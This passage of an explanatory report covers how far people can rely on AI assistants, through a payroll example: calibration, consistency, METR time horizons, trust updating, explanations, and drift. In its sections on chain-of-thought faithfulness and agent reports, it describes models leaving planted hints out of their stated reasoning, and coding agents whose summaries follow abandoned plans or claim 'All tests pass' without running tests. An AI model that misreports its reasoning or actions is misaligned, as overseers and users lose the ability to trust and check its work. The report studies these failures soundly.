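Assistant A is perfectly calibrated. If the officer has time to check 150 claims, she can pick the ones with 80% or 60% confidence and find 33 of the 50 errors. If she checks 150 of assistant B's claims, she finds only eight errors, because B is right about 95% of the time whatever confidence it gives.

Researchers often summarise miscalibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

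$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here *b* is a row of the table, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of claims in that row, and *N* is the total number of claims. The error is 0 for assistant A and 0.05 for assistant B.

Calibration alone isn't enough. An assistant that gave 95% confidence for every claim would also have a calibration error of 0, but the officer wouldn't know which 50 claims to check. *Discrimination* measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

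Rabanser and colleagues asked AI agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. On GAIA, some of the newest models had worse discrimination than older ones.

### The same request twice

Two assistants can be equally accurate without being equally reliable. To measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and average this quantity over the tasks:

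$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Imagine one assistant that is always right about half of the claims and always wrong about the rest, and another that has an even chance of being right about any claim. Both are 50% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. With experience, the officer could learn which claims to give the first assistant. She could never learn this about the second.

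Real agents fall in between. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on the 26 valid tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded it five times, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Their definition of reliability includes calibration and safety as well as consistency across runs and conditions.

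| Dimension | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, took similar steps and used similar resources | Outcomes varied in all models |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up when tools failed, formats changed or the request was reworded | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but models differed widely on rewording |
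| Predictability | Whether confidence matched accuracy and separated successes from failures | Calibration improved, but discrimination improved on only one benchmark |
| Safety | How often agents broke set rules, and how serious the breaches were | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common breach |

The overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Safety is reported separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

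The result on rewording is surprising because it means a model can handle a broken database connection but fail when someone writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The result on charges and refunds is closest to her own work.

The consistency score is a flawed measure of progress because it can fall as a model improves. A model that always fails a hard task scores 1, while a model that solves it three times in five scores 0.04. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

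The study also used only two benchmarks and one way of turning a model into an agent on each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, the review proposes also measuring whether they can recover from failures and whether people can govern them.

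### Long jobs and rare failures

Small failure rates add up over a long job. If running the monthly payroll takes 50 steps, and the assistant completes each step correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it gets through all 50 without a mistake is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or about 60%. To get through all 50 steps 99% of the time, it could fail on only about one step in 5,000.

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which may be wrong. As many as 99% of months could go perfectly if the failures all happen in the same few months, perhaps because of a corrupt data file, but only half of months would if none has more than one failure. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's measure, suggests that newer models complete longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable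 and adapt better to their mistakes.

It takes a lot of testing to show that failures are rare. Suppose the officer checks 300 representative claims and finds no errors. An assistant that fails on 1% of claims would still pass this test about one time in 20, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. She can therefore only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate this limit. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 30 claims without an error would still allow a rate of about 10%.

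The rule works only if the trials resemble the cases that will follow. Three hundred clean weekday claims are no evidence about night shifts. Accuracy can also change after testing.

### Usually right or dependably right

METR's figures show how much the length of task a model can complete depends on the reliability required. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing people, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is the length at which it is 80%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

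The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. A user who needs it to succeed four times in five would therefore need to give it tasks less than a tenth as long as a user who accepts success half the time. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* similarly argues that demanding more reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

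Which model looks best can also depend on the reliability required. At 50%, Opus 4.5 was well ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 2 hours 53 minutes. At 80%, it no longer had a large lead. According to the METR statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, its horizon was five minutes shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes, a difference that may well be noise.

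The 80% figures are less solid than the 50% ones. METR reads both off the same simple curve, and *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, included as a check on the main result. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task length. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%.

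On the newer set of tasks, METR estimates Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to just over twelve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the statistical model lowered the 50% horizon estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so newer AI models have probably not closed the gap between the two.

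### Do people generalise correctly from one task to another?

A payroll officer who also asks the assistant to draft letters and explain tax codes needs a separate estimate of its accuracy for each task. Lee and See called this functional specificity. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people form separate estimates.

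In one experiment, 240 American adults did three tasks with what looked like a single AI system. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

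People carried their estimates of the AI's accuracy over to the next task. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, or about 4 by another method. Once the researchers accounted for these estimates, the AI's actual score on the earlier task made no further difference. People were also more likely to hand a decision to the AI when they believed it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in themselves.

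Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A new user has little evidence besides the system's performance on earlier tasks, and a system that writes good English may well be better than average at planning a trip. But carrying trust over was misleading in this experiment, because the AI's accuracy differed so much between tasks. An officer who trusts the assistant's explanation of a tax code because the assistant writes good letters may be making the same mistake.

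Within each task, people also learned slowly. Before the first round, participants said how their estimate would change if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. From this, the researchers worked out how many past cases each person's belief was worth, and how far Bayes' rule would move it. For example, someone whose estimate of 70% is worth ten past cases should lower it by 6.4 points after one wrong answer:

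$$\frac{0 - 0.7}{10 + 1} \approx -0.064$$

On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

That average combines two kinds of response, as people seem to ignore most feedback and respond almost fully to the rest. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 rounds and found that people left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. Estimates moved 0.494 times as far as Bayes' rule requires over all the rounds, but 0.949 times as far when people did change them.

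Biswas and colleagues warn against reading the second figure as evidence of nearly perfect learning, since it leaves out every case where people did not respond. People may also have left an estimate unchanged because they didn't bother to move the slider for a small change of mind. Still, people who never moved it ended the tasks about as far from the AI's true accuracy as they began, with an average gap of 29.5 points. Everyone else reduced the gap from 30.5 points to 21.1, though the feedback was equally surprising for both groups.

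AI systems also fail at some tasks that people find easy while succeeding at others that people find hard. Earlier studies had found that people judge a system as less accurate after it makes mistakes on easy tasks, so Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected such mistakes to reduce reliance more than mistakes on hard tasks.

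Researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer set a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so participants did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

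Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages alone don't show whether people learned which diagrams the tool got wrong.

The bids also fell by only six cents when the tool's value fell by 20. With a reward of 50 cents, a tool that is right nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that is right half the time is worth 25 cents. Participants may have bid cautiously because they had to write their own instructions for the tool or because some disliked gambling, but the pattern fits the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found.

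### Telling people how accurate the adviser is

If people are slow to learn an adviser's accuracy, it might help to tell them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tried this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and participants earned money for picking the honest one. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

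GPT-4 guessed correctly on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers used its guesses to create three advisers, choosing transcripts so that one adviser was right about one in a set of five, another about two and the third about three. Participants made their own guesses, then saw the adviser's and could switch. Only some participants knew the adviser's accuracy.

The worst adviser was right only 20% of the time. Participants who didn't know this did worse with its advice than they had alone, while those who knew relied on it less and avoided this drop in performance. The middling adviser didn't improve participants' results, whether or not they knew its accuracy. The best adviser, at 60%, improved their results in both conditions, and knowing its accuracy made little difference to how much they relied on it. Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation is that participants had assumed the AI was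 good at detecting lies, so the accuracy figure changed their behaviour only when it was lower than they expected.

Disclosure worked in this experiment under very favourable conditions, because the figure described exactly the five transcripts participants were judging. The payroll vendor's 95% describes the claims the vendor tested. If the officer's claims are harder, even a correctly reported figure could lead to the over-reliance that disclosure prevented here.

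### Human colleagues

The officer could ask the same questions about a human colleague, but she would usually have less evidence. If she checks 20 of an experienced clerk's decisions each month and finds no errors for three months, his error rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three. She probably didn't choose those decisions at random, and she is more likely to remember a mistake that caused an argument. She can't easily test his consistency by asking the same question twice, because he will remember his first answer. To find out whether he is well calibrated, she would have to write down how sure he was each time and whether he turned out to be right, which hardly anyone does with a colleague.

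A small record can still be more informative about a person than about an AI system. A clerk who correctly handles a complicated night-shift claim can almost certainly handle a simple weekday one, so the officer can learn a lot from a few hard cases. The same inference is riskier with an AI system, which may fail on the simple claim even after handling the complicated one.

People's results also depend on their working conditions. A clerk may make more mistakes when half the office is on leave, for example. Epoch AI notes that some of the people who attempted METR's tasks failed because of interruptions or boredom, probably in part because the payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early.

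## What does an explanation add?

An accuracy figure describes a whole set of claims, but the payroll officer has to decide about one claim at a time. If the assistant explains why it blocked a claim, she may be able to tell whether that decision was right. How much the explanation helps depends mostly on whether she can check it.

### Three things called explanation

Suppose a nurse contracted for eight-hour shifts works from 10 pm to 7 am and claims an hour of overtime. The assistant blocks the claim because it uses the rota's finish time, 6 am, instead of the time she clocked out. When the officer asks why, the assistant could answer in three ways.

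| Kind of explanation | The assistant's answer | What the officer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence she can check | "10 pm to 6 am is eight hours", with a link to the clock record | Open the record, see 7 am and find the mistake |
| Account of how the assistant reached its decision | "The finish time had the most influence" | Learn what mattered to the decision, but not whether it was right |
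| Justification written afterwards | "The agreement pays overtime only for hours beyond the contracted shift" | Agree with a true statement that doesn't settle the claim |

Only the evidence lets her find the mistake directly, because she can compare it with a record that the assistant didn't write. The account may make her wonder about the finish time, but she still has to find the clock record herself. The assistant could give the same justification for any overtime claim it blocked, rightly or wrongly.

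Evidence is also useful when it played no part in the decision. If the clock record and the arithmetic support an answer, the answer is right, however the assistant reached it. But an account of the assistant's reasoning is useful only if it is true.

Researchers use the word "explanation" for all three. In *Explain to Decide*, a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, Rogha (2023) notes that researchers often treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as the same thing and have not agreed on a definition of either. One definition in the review separates how understandable an explanation is from how complete it is. A complete explanation of a neural network would include every internal parameter and all the mathematics, which would not help a payroll officer.

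Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the output, *plausible* if people find it coherent and understandable, and *useful* if it helps them reach their goal. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can make people confident in an answer for no good reason.

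### Why better results can mislead

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results.

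This is easy to see for questions with two possible answers. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, an explanation changes the user's accuracy by

$$p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two Δs are the increases in how often she accepts right and wrong advice. Take an adviser that is right 87% of the time and an explanation that makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept anything. Accuracy rises by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points, although the explanation has told nobody which answers to accept.

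Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned more for correct answers.

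On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations brought no significant improvement over confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the average hardly changed. When an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point rise in how often people accept its right answers offsets about a five-point rise in how often they accept its wrong ones, so over-reliance can grow a lot without changing average accuracy.

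Book reviews were an exception. Highlighting raised accuracy on them by five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less.

They also tried highlighting the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, possibly because having a reason to doubt the AI isn't enough to identify the right answer.

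### Thinking before seeing the advice

People may accept an explanation without thinking about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make them think first. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, right about three-quarters of the time, suggested replacements and listed the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour.

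Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a pause or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

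Making people think first reduced over-reliance, but wrong advice still left them much worse off than no advice. Overall, people did about equally well with either way of showing advice, at 56% and 57%, compared with 42% without AI. Since thinking first helped when the AI was wrong but made little difference overall, it may also have led people to reject some correct suggestions.

Everyone who got advice also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations did harm. It suggests that users' opinions are a poor test of a system, because people who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse when it was wrong. The payroll officer could make herself think first, as some groups in the experiment had to, by deciding a sample of claims before she opens the assistant's list.

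### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from it. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, it gives them no more reason to check.

Participants in the experiments had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the error.

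In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the route made no detectable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size alone takes a long time, so having a route to follow saves a lot of work. In a second experiment, people received the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"), which was no better than no explanation. In a third, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

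The mazes help explain why highlighting failed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, whereas highlighted praise in a beer review proves very little, because the reviewer may go on to say that the beer was awful. The proof also has to be easy to check, since the maze route described in words contained the same proof as the highlighted one and didn't help. For the payroll officer, a link to one line of the clock record is more useful than a correct reference to a 60-page agreement.

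Mistakes in real work are harder to see than a route that goes through a wall. An assistant can cite a genuine clause but apply it to the wrong group of staff, and the officer will notice only if she knows which staff the clause covers.

### Documents beside the explanation

Unlike these three papers, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that wrote its own explanations. In the experiment, which also forms part of Sun's thesis, 208 people acted as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, participants saw a language model's verdict of true or false, its certainty, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

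| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. However, people with a written explanation opened fewer of the documents. Even so, 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, which gave people links to outside sources, only 10–28% clicked on them. People probably checked more here because the documents were in the same window, which fits the argument about the effort of checking.

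Warren and colleagues conclude that easy access to evidence let people judge the verdicts well with or without an explanation. This is plausible, but everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Participants also used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though they could have chosen more research without penalty.

The more people trusted the system, the less they relied on the documents, so the documents probably gave the least help to those most inclined to accept a wrong answer. Some participants also took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable, although the researchers had removed all source names.

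### Does the stated reasoning match the real reasoning?

Many language models now write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. It looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. To find out whether it is a *faithful explanation*, researchers plant a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a note that the user thinks the answer is C.
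3. They keep the cases where the hint changed the answer.
4. They count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The score is then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

Anthropic's researchers ran this test on two models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had mattered, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was also longer on average than faithful reasoning, so more detail does not indicate more honesty. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

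Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

When the hint was the user's own opinion, the models mentioned it only 54% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the six kinds of hint. Anyone can give this kind by accident. If the payroll officer writes "this claim looks wrong to me, can you check it?", the assistant may agree because she said so and then give an overtime rule as its reason.

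Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and leave it out of their answers deliberately, though answers are also usually shorter and leave out much else. The cause matters less to the officer than the omission, since she may see only the answer.

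These scores are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them. In one sign of this, a model is asked whether the first of two shifts was longer and, separately, whether the second was, and it gives the same answer to both questions with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

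*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view. Its test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer altered versions of the question. The improvement in its predictions when it also sees the explanation is the *simulatability gain*:

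$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

If the officer could predict the assistant's decision on 70% of slightly altered claims without its explanation, and on 80% with it, the gain would be 10 percentage points. The paper argues that models' explanations of themselves do help in this way. This is compatible with the results of the hint test, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others well enough to be useful. But the omitted influence may be the one that matters. If the assistant treats claims differently because of an employee's past complaints, a description of how it applies the overtime rules could predict most of its decisions without revealing this.

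According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that the written reasoning of some of their newest models has become less dependable for monitoring. The companies mostly rely on their own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare. Users also can't run the hint test on the full reasoning if the company keeps it private. Davies and Bearman accept that companies have legitimate reasons for doing so, such as stopping competitors from training models on the reasoning.

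### What agents did and what they reported

People who give an agent a long task often read only its summary afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions with real software developers. The agents wrote the plans and reports, while the surrounding software recorded each action.

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action from the report alone, it scored about 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Low coverage is expected, because a typical session had 59 actions, a typical report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even an honest report of that length could cover only about 7% of the session. A good summary leaves out most of what happened, so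 the low figures mainly show that a report can't replace the record of actions.

More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done (rank correlation 0.55). When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to follow what it had done. On average, agents abandoned 28% of the steps they had planned. The researchers measured resemblance crudely, by sorting steps into six types, such as reading files or running commands, and comparing their order. They can't tell why the reports resemble the abandoned plans, and the result doesn't show that agents mean to deceive anyone.

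Departing from a plan wasn't a fault in itself, since developers were no more likely to correct the work afterwards. But such a departure could easily mislead the payroll officer. Suppose the assistant plans to check every claim against the clock records, finds that one department's records won't open, and uses the rota for that department instead. If its report follows the plan, she will read that it checked every claim against the clock records.

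The researchers also found reports of results that nothing in the record supported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched the test files but never ran a test. The frequency of such claims is uncertain because the automatic method for judging them agreed poorly with manual judgements. In these cases, the officer needs the report to include evidence that someone could check, such as the test results themselves.

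### Don't people do the same?

Human experts misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their judgements, so they report a cause that seems plausible.

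This was in effect a planted hint, and the shoppers failed the test as clearly as any language model. People's explanations may also affect listeners in a similar way, since Bansal and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which listeners were led to agree by explanations that were wrong. It would therefore be unfair to reject an AI adviser merely because its stated reasons may not be its real ones. The officer should ask an experienced clerk, as well as the AI, for the clause and the clock record.

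Unfaithful reasoning is easier to measure in a model than in a clerk, at least for someone with the time and access to test it. A researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times, with and without a hint, which isn't possible with a clerk. Unfaithful reasoning can also do more damage in a model, because a hidden habit can affect every employer that uses the model, rather than just the claims on one clerk's desk.

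The officer also has better ways to hold a clerk to his reasons than she has with an assistant. If he says he blocked a claim because of the rule on breaks, she can expect him to apply that rule next week, and he will be embarrassed if he doesn't. Giving a reason may not make an assistant any more likely to follow it in its next decision.

The parallel with people doesn't excuse an assistant's false reports of its actions either. Nisbett and Wilson studied whether people know why they made a judgement. A clerk may not know why he distrusts a particular claim, but he normally knows whether he opened the clock record. If he says he opened it when he didn't, his manager will treat that as carelessness or a lie. An assistant that falsely reports checking a record should be treated no more leniently.

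## How does an AI system change after it has been tested, and how is the change measured?

The payroll officer's tests of accuracy, consistency and explanations show how the assistant performed on the day she ran them. *Drift* is a later change in how the assistant behaves or in the cases it is given. Before she relies on an old test, the officer needs to know what could have made it out of date and how large a change must be for her checks to detect it.

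### What can change

Suppose she tested the assistant on 1,000 claims in January, kept the claims and the correct decisions, and ran the same test again in June. The second test would reveal some kinds of change but not others.

| What changed | Payroll example | Does the January test reveal it in June? |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | A new night ward doubles the share of night claims | No, because the January claims have the old mix |
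| The right answer | A new agreement pays overtime after seven and a half hours, not eight | No, because the January answers follow the old agreement |
| The model | The vendor retrains, replaces or compresses it | Yes, if the test includes the kinds of claim affected |
| The surrounding system | The vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions | Yes, if she tests through the same system she uses for real claims |

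A change in the cases an AI system handles can lower its accuracy even if the software stays the same. Because the payroll assistant is much worse at night claims, raising their share from 10% to 20% would cut its accuracy from 95% to 91%. The officer could predict this drop if she had recorded its accuracy on night and weekday claims separately.

The right answer can also change. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deciding how AI systems should handle different requests, gives the example of a supplier that often changes its return policy. An assistant with an old copy of the policy keeps giving an answer that used to be right. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that problems like these look the same to a user, who sees only a wrong answer, but need different remedies. The officer would need new test cases if the claims had changed, and a new rulebook if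 the agreement had changed.

An early study of model change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A provider can also change a model more subtly through compression, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. This makes the model cheaper to run but may reduce its accuracy. Abbas and colleagues warn that even a tiny average loss of accuracy can do harm if it falls mainly on rare but serious cases.

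The system around a model includes the instructions the model receives before the user's message, filters on its answers, the tools it can use, and the routing that decides which model or server handles a request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions answered users of the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can change a model, its safety policies and the infrastructure that runs it while customers keep using the same address.

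### What a change in the average can hide

Chen and colleagues traced GPT-4's fall on prime numbers to a change in how it answered, a more specific cause than a loss of mathematical ability. When asked to reason step by step, the March version did so, writing about 640 characters per answer, whereas the June version wrote about four. The June version also called almost every number composite. It scored about 50% because half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime. The same behavior would have scored close to zero on a list of only primes and nearly 100% on a list of only composites.

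A model can get better at a task while becoming less useful. The March and June versions of GPT-4 also wrote solutions to 50 programming problems, and the researchers submitted these unedited to a website that checks such solutions. The site accepted 52% of the March solutions and 10% of the June ones. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After the researchers removed the extra text, the site accepted 70% of the June solutions and still 52% of the March ones. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that used the code unedited would have failed.

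OpenAI offered the two versions separately and labelled them by date. The study therefore shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but not that anyone changed a model secretly.

A simple measure of drift is the probability that two versions give different outcomes for the same request:

$$D = P\big(g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

where *x* is a request drawn from the cases the system meets, and *g* is the outcome each version gives. Abbas and colleagues propose this measure for outcomes such as answering a request, declining it or passing it to a person. Chen and colleagues had used the same idea under the name "mismatch".

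Suppose the old and new versions of the payroll assistant disagree on 60 of the officer's 1,000 claims, so *D* is 6%. The new version corrects 30 of the old one's errors and makes 30 new ones. Both versions are 95% accurate, but 3% of claims are newly wrong. The officer may be least likely to catch these new errors, because the assistant used to get those claims right.

When there are only two outcomes, such as approving or blocking a claim, she can calculate the share of newly wrong cases from *D* and the change in accuracy:

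$$\text{newly wrong} = \frac{D - (\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy})}{2}$$

In the example this is (6% − 0)/2, or 3%. With more than two possible answers, a wrong answer can change into a different wrong answer, so the formula gives an upper limit. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's score on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of its answers went from right to wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

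Some of this disagreement would occur without any update, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey questions twice. The March version's answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time and the June version's 7.0%, while the two versions' answers differed from each other on 27% of questions. The first two figures are needed to tell how much of the 27% came from the update. The officer should likewise run her claims through the old version twice before she blames an update for a 6% difference.

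*D* also leaves out changes that don't alter the outcome. For example, it doesn't count a case where both versions block a claim but the new one gives the employee a false reason. Such changes may not affect accuracy either. In a study Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its original level.

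### How many cases does a comparison need?

Small tests can't distinguish a real fall in accuracy from bad luck. Suppose the old version is 95% accurate and the officer wants to know whether the new one has fallen to 90%. She accepts a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, which statisticians call a two-sided test at the 5% level. She also wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which they call 80% *power*. To meet both conditions, the difference she is looking for must be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the false alarms and 0.84 for the power.) If she tests each version on a separate random sample of *n* claims, she needs about

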